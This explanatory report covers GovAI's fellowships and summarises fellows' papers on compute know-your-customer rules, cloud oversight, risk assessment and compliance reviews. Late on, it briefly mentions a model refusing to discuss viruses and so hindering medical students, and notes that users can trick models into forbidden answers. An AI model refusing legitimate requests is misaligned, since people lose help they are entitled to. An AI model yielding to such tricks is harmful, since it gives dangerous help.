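# The GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships: research outputs and alumni

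## What are the GovAI fellowships, and what do they produce?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. It studies how governments and companies should manage advanced artificial intelligence, and trains people to work in this field, known as AI governance. Its main training programme is the seasonal fellowship, a paid three-month post in which a newcomer to the field carries out one project under a supervisor. Most fellows do research, but since 2026 some have instead organised events, written policy memos or done other practical work.

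GovAI grew out of a research group that started at Yale University in 2016, followed by an Oxford programme in 2017. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, set up GovAI under its present name inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. An earlier history on GovAI's website gave 2018 as the founding year, whereas GovAI (2026) counts from the Yale group. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's standing as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment, so it became an independent nonprofit. Its staff stayed in the city of Oxford, and outside charities were its fiscal sponsors until it set up its own legal entities in 2024. The UK office moved to King's Cross in central London in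 April 2025. On 13 November 2026 GovAI announced a permanent office in Washington.

### A Research Track fellowship from start to finish

The UK fellowship has a Research Track and an Applied Track. Fellows on the Research Track investigate a topic they choose. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, the next cohort will work in London from 18 January to 9 April 2027, and each fellow will receive a £12,000 salary and help with travel costs.

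Candidates for that cohort first sent in a written application, and those who did well enough took an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. GovAI scheduled a paid, remote work test for August 2026. Remote interviews and reference checks followed in September, with final decisions due in October. GovAI selects for clear and even-handed writing, useful expertise, good judgment about which research directions are worth pursuing, and openness to feedback. It doesn't require a particular degree.

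Very few people get in. An early 2026 job advertisement, GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, put the acceptance rate at 0.5%.

Fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a research proposal with their supervisor, who comes from GovAI's staff or wider network. They choose their own topics, but GovAI's managers collect project suggestions from colleagues and contacts before each cohort arrives. Fellows spend the remaining ten weeks on the project. The supervisor comments on the substance, while a research manager, who looks after about 15 fellows, meets each of them weekly, keeps their projects on schedule and helps them look for jobs afterwards.

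During those weeks, fellows also present their work to one another at work-in-progress meetings. GovAI also runs weekly seminars, workshops and question sessions with outside experts. The project can result in a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, so a successful fellowship may not produce anything listed in an academic database.

The Washington version is a separate programme with its own rules, though it follows the same steps on the same dates. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows receive $21,000, must already have the right to work in the United States, and focus on American policy, with an emphasis on engaging both parties. People who already work in a Washington think tank or government office can sometimes join part-time.

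### Practical projects and year-long scholars

GovAI first tried the Applied Track in summer 2026. Its reasoning was that organisations in the field were short of operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who deal with policymakers, and a research fellowship does little to train any of these. Dates, pay and selection stages match the Research Track. The difference lies in where the project comes from. Applied fellows take on work that GovAI or a partner organisation has proposed, and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* names four of the partners from the first summer:

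- the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks
- Far.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety
- the AI Governance Initiative at the Oxford Martin School, part of the University of Oxford

Past applied projects include running a series of events, designing a training programme for policymakers, developing a brand and outreach strategy for an AI safety organisation, and building software to automate an organisation's routine tasks. One fellow wrote a set of policy memos to inform an ongoing policy process. Such work may matter a good deal to the organisation that requested it without producing a public document that names the fellow.

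Research scholars hold a separate, longer post, a one-year fixed contract that typically pays £75,000 to £95,000 in London, according to GovAI's *Research Scholar*. They can run several projects at once, advise policymakers, go on secondment to a government department or start a new organisation. GovAI supported 14 of them in 2024 and 15 in 2025. GovAI also employs "Research Fellows", who are longer-term staff on renewable two-year contracts, separate from the seasonal fellowships. A seasonal fellow can later move into these longer posts. Lennart Heim, who became a prominent researcher on computing power, joined as a Winter Fellow, then became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024).

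### How the programme grew

In 2022 the fellowship was small, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes it as an opportunity for "early-career individuals". GovAI's call for the following summer, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited early-career researchers to Oxford for three months. At that time, selection consisted of a written submission, a work test and an interview, with no reasoning test. GovAI's annual reports give the following figures for the years since.

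| Year | Seasonal fellows | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | no figure |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 |
| 2026 | about 100 (planned) | no figure |

Applications grew far faster than the number of places between 2023 and 2024. Dividing fellows by applications gives roughly 3.6% for 2023 and 0.4% for 2024. These figures are approximate because people apply months before a cohort starts, often in the previous calendar year, but the fall is too large for timing to explain. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of 2025 fellows as 81 in its account of the training programmes and 74 in the director's opening note, and does not explain the difference. The higher number fits the 125% rise over 2024 that GovAI also reports.

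As the fellowships grew, they also took in a wider range of people. By summer 2024, GovAI was inviting established professionals new to the field as well as beginners, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) also notes more mid- and late-career applicants. Recent cohorts have included senior government officials, senior academics, lawyers, journalists and software engineers. In 2025, GovAI went from two cohorts a year to three by adding one in Washington. The Washington office hosted 13 fellows in fall 2025 and 17 in summer 2026, while each London cohort now has about 40 to 50.

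### One project: Western AI essays in Chinese media

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who had trained in Chinese, was a Winter Fellow in London in early 2026. He studied what happens to Western writing about transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake economies and the balance of power between states) once it reaches readers in mainland China. He published his findings in AI Frontiers that May as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

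Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed one of four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should stay ahead through a state-led AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states may deter each other from building superintelligence. In "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine a race between the United States and China. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, surveys the dangers of powerful AI and possible defences in "The Adolescence of Technology".

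Coverage was mostly respectful, and Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they reported an essay without taking a side. Amodei's essay and "AI 2027" each drew more than 20 articles and, by his estimate, probably over a million readers. "Situational Awareness" drew 13 articles and "Superintelligence Strategy" drew six.

The sources left out much of the essays' politics. Rivalry between the United States and China is central to all four essays, yet only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay, which names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. One financial news outlet published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Because the originals remain freely accessible in China and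 some sources openly discuss the passages about China, Duff thinks individual writers and editors made these cuts without instruction from the state. His inference is reasonable, but he has no direct evidence of how any editor decided.

Duff concludes that Western authors can inform Chinese readers about AI risk without deliberate outreach, and that diplomats in talks with China can skip some of the basics, at least with participants who follow technology. The first claim has better support than the second. He looked only at outlets that had chosen to cover the essays, so he cannot tell how many ignored them, nor can he tell from a neutral summary whether its readers were persuaded. He relies on Matt Sheehan's earlier research on how Chinese AI regulation takes shape to connect commentators to officials, and says only that the commentators "may have significant influence". The percentages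 for single essays are also based on about twenty articles at most.

The project is typical in form, though not in subject. It is short, came out about five weeks after the fellowship ended, and is aimed at people who make or debate policy. Duff credits his supervisor, Oliver Guest, with the idea, which suggests how much a supervisor can contribute to a fellow's own topic.

### Why the outputs are hard to list

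GovAI publishes a post for each cohort, titled "What Did Our Fellows Work On?", that presents the projects as images. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) consists of a few introductory paragraphs and 36 image cards. The image filenames include the fellows' names and are numbered from 02 to 37, with Duff's at 13. A reader can therefore work out who took part, but can't search the page for a project's title or subject. The posts for earlier cohorts, back to summer 2022, have the same drawback.

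Counting the cards is also an unreliable way to measure a cohort's size. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) has 16 cards for 17 fellows, so the 36 London cards are best read as a minimum.

The annual reports contain searchable lists of publications, but these cover the whole organisation and do not mark which works came from fellows. Crediting a paper to the fellowships therefore requires a source that connects the two, such as a footnote or acknowledgement in the paper, a biography of the author, or a page on GovAI's website. Duff's essay is easy to credit because he writes in it that he did the research during a seasonal fellowship. His biography in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a list from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he went next, describes the same project.

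The same test applies to other entries in the 2025 list. Luca Righetti's report on AI and bioterrorism is a staff paper, because Righetti was running GovAI's threat modelling team that year. Amelia Michael's comparison of data centre costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates is a research scholar's work, not a seasonal fellow's, because GovAI lists Michael among the research scholars who joined in 2025. Daniel Schwarcz and four other outside authors ran a trial of AI tools for legal work with Sam Manning, a GovAI economist, but co-authoring a paper with Manning does not make them fellows. Dates matter too, because someone like Heim may have written one paper as a fellow and the next as an employee.

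The test is strict and will miss fellows whose biographies never mention GovAI or whose memos stayed inside a government department. It can also give the programme too much credit, since GovAI says that some fellows use the three months to extend work they had already begun. A footnote showing that someone worked on a paper during a fellowship doesn't establish whether the paper would have existed without the fellowship.

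## What did fellows propose on computing power?

Regulators are interested in computing power, or compute, because training a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide. A few companies make the chips and a few more rent them out, so a government can oversee most large-scale training through those companies.

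Lennart Heim, the former Winter Fellow, co-wrote two papers that build on this idea. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American companies renting out compute should check who their largest customers are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider set of duties for those companies.

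Only the 2024 paper has a documented link to a seasonal fellowship. According to an author footnote, Stephen Zekany, one of its seven primary authors, did the work as a Summer Research Fellow at GovAI. Both papers list Janet Egan's affiliation as Harvard Kennedy School, and neither they nor her short biography on Just Security mention a GovAI fellowship. The 2023 paper is therefore best described as the work of a GovAI researcher and an outside co-author.

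### Checking who rents the chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers did not have to verify their customers' identities. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned this access from China and Macau.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own supply. They also thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones. A provider can see how much compute each customer uses and cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has left the country.

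They proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, modelled on the rules that make banks identify their clients and report suspicious activity. It had four recommendations for the US government:

- Set a threshold of total computation above which the scheme applies. It would start at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, and the government would review it regularly.
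- Require providers to verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases.
- Create a unit in the Department of Commerce to design the scheme with industry and enforce it.
- Persuade other countries to adopt matching rules.

Most of the information would stay with the provider. A customer approaching the threshold would submit its incorporation papers, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It would also explain in general terms what it would use the compute for. The provider would check these details against official registries, record whom it had served or refused, and watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose.

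The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, a request for far more compute than the leading models need, and being on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Officials could then order the provider to stop serving that customer. Egan and Heim also proposed requiring providers to get a licence before selling above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List, but they did not propose extending this requirement to Chinese companies that are not on the list.

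Cost is an obvious objection, since American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim replied that their threshold would cover only a handful of models. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a customer working at that scale could afford the paperwork. This answer is convincing for the scheme's early years, but they also expected the compute used in training to keep doubling every six to 12 months, so an unchanged threshold would cover more customers each year.

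On privacy, they replied that providers would count the hours customers used chips, as they already do for billing, and would not look at code or data. They conceded that a provider would then have trouble checking whether a customer's stated purpose is true.

They also used banking to argue that reporting rules need enforcement. American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial fines for providers that deliberately broke the rules, and suggested rewards for employees who exposed violations.

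### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues proposed identity checks as one part of a larger system in which compute providers would help the government regulate AI developers, much as banks help it police money laundering. They gave providers four roles and judged how feasible each was in early 2024.

| Role | What the provider must do | Feasibility in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data with guarded buildings, updated hardware and secure networks | Good enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against state-backed hackers |
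| Record keeper | Keep data on who used how much compute, and release it when the law requires | High, since providers already keep most of it |
| Verifier | Confirm who the customer is, what kind of work it is running and how much compute it uses | Likely for very large jobs, but not for details of code or training data |
| Enforcer | Limit or withdraw compute when a customer breaks the rules | High for whole accounts, but not yet possible for individual models |

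Record keeping is mostly passive, while verification requires the provider to check what a customer has told it. For example, a developer might declare that it is training several models, each too small to require reporting. The provider would compare that declaration with the developer's actual pattern of use and refer any mismatch to the regulator.

Enforcement requires the most government action. Officials would have to decide who may use how much compute, set up formal channels with providers, and give customers a way to appeal. When the paper came out in March 2024, US law did not explicitly allow the government to make a provider stop a training run because of what the finished model might do.

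The system is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, as Anthropic did to Amazon. In such cases both sides profit from fast progress and have a reason to hide violations. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, whistleblower schemes, licences for providers and possibly antitrust limits on the partnerships. These remedies are sensible, but they would have the government supervise the largest developers almost directly, which the use of providers was largely meant to avoid.

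### What a provider could learn from its bills

An example with illustrative figures shows how much billing records can reveal. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the US government chose in October 2023, and assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

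A customer with 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 289 days, or 2.9 million chip-days. Heim and colleagues give a higher estimate of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. That works out to only about 2.1 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip. The number of chip-days needed depends heavily on how efficiently the customer uses the hardware, which the provider has to estimate.

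Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 300 days. The provider's records contain the type and number of chips, the hours of use and how the chips were connected. From these records and the assumed speed, the provider can calculate that the customer performed at most about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just enough to cross the threshold. Using that many chips on a fast network would also suggest that the customer was training a model.

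The provider could not tell from the bill whether the customer had trained one large model or ten smaller ones, used the chips to run a finished model for the public, or left many of them idle. Egan and Heim note that even if the customer trained only one model, repeated attempts can bring total use to two to four times the compute of the training run itself. The bill also contains nothing about the training data or the model's abilities.

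Power consumption and network traffic can narrow down what kind of computing job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that they often collect such data already. The paper also cites research in which software used similar data to tell apart AI jobs based on ten different model designs, with 95% accuracy. But most researchers in this area had created their own test jobs, which were probably more uniform than real ones, and even a 5% error rate could mean too many false reports to regulators. Heim and colleagues therefore propose combining automated checks with customers' declarations and follow-up questions.

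Heim and colleagues suggest using confidential computing to verify finer details, such as which data a developer used. This set of hardware features could let a customer prove one fact about a computing job without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested it for this purpose in commercial use.

### Ways around the threshold

A customer could divide its work among providers. In the example above, it could rent 10,000 chips for 100 days from each of three companies in turn. The total would be the same, but each company would see only about 35% of the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of it, so none of the three would receive one.

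They proposed that providers share information about large customers, perhaps through a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on both companies' lists. Antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors, so they asked the government to publish guidance.

Heim and colleagues added that providers should look at the rate of use as well as the total. They also doubted that splitting a training run across providers was practical. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the previous one, so if the threshold sits just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under it. That reasoning applies to a training run far above the threshold, but a developer content with a run slightly above it would need only two providers, so the scheme still depends on companies sharing information.

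Customers could also move to providers outside American control. Egan and Heim pointed out that American technology companies owned most of the world's large data centres, and proposed starting with diplomacy in Europe and Japan. Later, countries could create a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues considered the tougher option of selling the most advanced chips only to countries that joined the scheme. They acknowledged that this might damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies led in chipmaking. Neither paper works out the legal details of an international scheme, so the problem of customers switching providers remains largely unresolved.

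As training algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute, so over time a fixed threshold no longer covers some models it once would have. Both papers call for regular reviews of the threshold. Egan and Heim add that it could also rise if society became better at managing the risks. Heim and colleagues would supplement the threshold with other criteria, such as the type of training data or, once a model is in use, its ability to act with little supervision.

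Some dangerous models would fall below any workable threshold. Egan and Heim mention smaller models that raise concerns about biochemical weapons and leave those models to other safeguards.

### What the US government did

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same month Egan and Heim published their paper. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models above the threshold.

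In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Unlike the KYC scheme in Egan and Heim, the rule covered small customers but left out American ones. Heim and colleagues noted criticism that checking all foreign customers would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American competitiveness. They argued for checks on domestic developers too, but only at the frontier.

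President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had not finalised the cloud-customer rule by then.

Export controls then became the main route for American policy on rented compute. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 let the Commerce Department consider some chip exports to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists know-your-customer (KYC) and remote-access safeguards among the conditions. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, issued guidance reminding exporters that they needed a licence for advanced chips intended for companies headquartered in China. Data centres that otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop existing use of these chips.

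The Bureau of Industry and Security went further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November. The rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

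Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the limit. Operators already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

By Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier illustration, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore affects much smaller customers than the 2023 order did.

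It closes part of the gap that Egan and Heim described, and its ownership checks resemble theirs. But the government now controls rented compute by licensing the chips behind it, and selects customers by where they are headquartered. The 2023 paper proposed requiring licences only for customers on the Entity List, with any wider controls to follow once providers' checks had shown where the risks lay.

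### Influence or resemblance?

GovAI appears to have given its advice to the relevant officials. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* mentions comments to Commerce on chip export controls, and its list of policy advice includes a submission by Heim and Egan on cloud access to controlled chips. The report credits Heim's work with shaping policy in the United States and Britain, but does not name a decision that he changed.

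GovAI also wrote that the US government was exploring KYC requirements for compute providers, linking to an executive order from January 2021, more than two years before the KYC paper. In that order, Trump directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify account holders to combat cyberattacks. Egan and Heim cite the order as a possible legal basis for their scheme, and also credit Microsoft, which had called for KYC rules in AI in May 2023. They developed a version of this existing idea for frontier AI.

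According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule and directed its release. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The fellows' and researchers' papers identified the loophole three years earlier, but that doesn't show they influenced the rule, and no official account credits them with it.

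## What did fellows write on standards, regulation and adapting to AI?

Rules on compute affect AI developers through their suppliers. Other fellows and research scholars studied what developers themselves should do about risky models and how the rest of society could prepare for such models.

Three of their papers pass the attribution test. Leonie Koessler worked on *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) during GovAI's 2023 Winter Fellowship, according to a note on the paper's first page. Jamie Bernardi co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) during the 2024 Winter Fellowship, according to Bernardi's page on the IAPS website. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts as research scholars' work because GovAI's pages on Aidan Homewood and John Lidiard,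 two of the paper's 14 authors, list them as research scholars. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), GovAI's report on how EU rules spread abroad, does not pass. It lists one author as a fellow of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and the other as GovAI's head of policy, and does not mention a GovAI fellowship.

### Risk assessment borrowed from other industries

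Airlines, nuclear power plants and banks have long used standard methods to work out what could go wrong and how likely it is. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten such methods for use by companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at a wide range of mental tasks. They focused on catastrophes such as several million deaths or a severe breakdown of the global order.

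They began with IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, and added popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They then dropped any that covered only business losses or couldn't handle rare but disastrous events. They also left out methods for preventing slips in routine work and for testing hardware reliability, though they thought both might matter more in future.

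The ten techniques cover three stages: finding risks, understanding them, and deciding which ones need action. Suppose a company is worried that someone will steal one of its models. It could use four of the techniques in turn:

1. With the fishbone method, staff start from the theft and keep asking how it might occur, until they reach causes such as a bribed employee or an insecure server.
2. With the Delphi technique, the company collects experts' forecasts of how likely the theft is. The experts can answer anonymously, so senior people are less likely to sway the rest.
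3. In a bow tie analysis, staff draw the theft in the middle of a diagram. Its causes go on one side, with measures to prevent it, and its consequences go on the other, with measures to limit the damage.
4. With a risk matrix, managers compare the theft with other risks by likelihood and severity, and decide which to tackle first.

Koessler and Schuett most strongly recommended the Delphi technique, risk matrices and organised lists of the types of risk a company might face. They were less keen on fault trees, which trace an accident back through the failures of individual parts. They suspected that a fault tree alone would be too simple to represent an AI catastrophe, which could involve technical, economic and political events that affect one another.

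They wanted companies to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it. Schuett and colleagues had earlier surveyed 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society. In that survey, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, and 94% that they should do so before training.

Koessler and Schuett admitted that risk managers in other industries would find the techniques obvious. They also warned that companies would still need to test their models directly for dangerous abilities. Several of the techniques also rely on expert judgment. An airline can compare its estimates with decades of accident records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a company could follow every step and still get badly wrong estimates.

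### Checking whether companies keep their promises

By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies were following these frameworks, so Homewood and colleagues proposed that each company hire an independent organisation to check. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to conduct them.

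A compliance review covers only whether a company does what its framework promises, not whether those promises are strong enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass.

Choosing a reviewer is difficult because no type of firm has all the necessary skills. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of auditing and handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. AI testing organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the technology but had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and hire AI specialists as subcontractors.

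The reviewer also has to turn broad promises into something it can check. For example, a company may promise to keep a model's safety case, its written argument that the model is safe enough, accurate after release. The paper breaks this promise into five questions with yes-or-no answers:

- Has the company made two staff members responsible for monitoring the safety case?
- Does the engineer on call have a procedure for escalating incidents?
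- Do product managers have a system for sorting user feedback?
- Does the company review possible threats every quarter?
- Do staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release?

A reviewer would test a random selection of such measures and report any that were missing. This is much easier than judging a general promise, although a company could satisfy all five and still have an inaccurate safety case.

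Homewood and colleagues set out three levels of ambition. They thought leading companies could manage either of the first two in their first review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI testing organisation | Accounting firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | High-level records, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
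| Method | Judge the framework as written | Check a short list of specific measures | Check a detailed list of specific measures |
| Made public | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delays | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

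How much a company publishes affects its competitors as well as the public. Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by comparison with models that others have already released. A published review could reassure these companies that a competitor is taking precautions, and so reduce the pressure to rush out untested models. But detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, so even the comprehensive approach would share the full results only privately with government bodies, industry groups and large customers.

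A failed review would matter most if it delayed something, such as training a new model or releasing a finished one. The company would decide in advance which actions it would delay and which parts of the framework were important enough to justify a delay. It could also choose which of the reviewer's findings to accept. This badly weakens the proposal, because a company under pressure to launch a product could dispute any finding that would delay the launch.

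### What could go wrong with a review

Companies must pay the reviewer's fees, and reviews also take time from managers, lawyers and other staff. Some of these costs are the same however small the review, so they are a greater burden for smaller companies. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with the reviewer and fix obvious problems beforehand, but they do not estimate what a review would cost.

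A reviewer with access to sensitive information is also a security risk. The paper cites research that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies could reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging the files they open and letting them read the most sensitive documents only on site.

The result itself may be wrong. A reviewer that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or own shares that would lose value. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services, and interviewing staff anonymously. They also point out that well-known auditors have reputations to protect. These measures would help, but the company would still choose and pay its own reviewer.

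Vague wording in a framework also makes it hard for a reviewer to conclude that a company has broken a promise. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic wrote in its own that it "may" ask outside experts for advice. The paper recommends replacing such wording with firm conditions, for instance by stating exactly when the company must consult an expert.

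The evidence that reviews improve compliance comes from other fields, where researchers have found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Auditors in those fields usually work with settled rules, so the benefit may be smaller for AI companies until their frameworks become more precise.

### How the proposals compare with state law

Three American states have since made safety frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the three laws are very similar. Developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish transparency reports about their models, and send state officials their catastrophic risk assessments and reports of critical safety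 incidents.

The laws require companies to assess risks, as Koessler and Schuett wanted. In Illinois, for example, a company's framework must cover risk assessment, mitigation, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's use of its own models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Only Illinois also requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must check whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and assess its internal controls.

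The audit is similar to the annual review that Homewood and colleagues proposed, except that developers can't opt out. It may also be more open because, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government agencies, developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The 2025 paper proposed publishing only the summary.

Some of the weaknesses remain. Carahsoft also reports that the auditor is not allowed to have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still hires the auditor, who may be lenient to keep a client. And because the audit tests compliance, the developer could probably pass with a framework that covers every required subject but commits the developer to little.

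The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and less for larger companies. Delaying a profitable model, as Homewood and colleagues suggested, could cost a company far more.

The similarity between the paper and the Illinois audit is weak evidence that the paper influenced it. Several earlier authors had recommended outside reviews of safety frameworks, as Homewood and colleagues acknowledge, and similar checks were common in finance, aviation and nuclear power. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the rest of the Act as largely modelled on the California and New York laws.

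### Adapting once a capability has spread

Frameworks and audits work best while a few large companies control the most capable models. Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that this control would weaken. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. By 2022 the company Mosaic was advertising GPT-3-level performance at about one-tenth of that cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise ever smaller companies and eventually, perhaps, private individuals.

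Safeguards inside the models can also fail. Users can trick a model into answering forbidden requests, and anyone with a copy of the model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Restrictions also get in the way of good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses may hinder medical students as well as terrorists.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore wanted governments and companies to put more effort into adaptation, meaning reducing the harm from an AI capability that people already have. They compared it to climate adaptation, in which societies adjust to reduce the impact of climate change that emissions cuts don't prevent.

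The paper divides the path from a new capability to its consequences into five steps: someone develops it, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on models affect the first two steps, while adaptation affects the last three, each through its own type of measure.

The paper illustrates them with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. A criminal could use a general-purpose AI model to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer. If one employee fell for a message, the criminal could copy secret designs for a weapon and sell them to a foreign government, which might build the weapon or learn to defeat it.

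| Type of measure | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the attack harder or less attractive | Hide employees' names and contact details; threaten credible punishment |
| Defence | Stop the messages from working | Train staff; flag suspicious emails; require a colleague's approval to open secret files |
| Remedy | Limit the damage after a theft | Keep false documents among the real ones; give experts fewer reasons to work for the foreign government |

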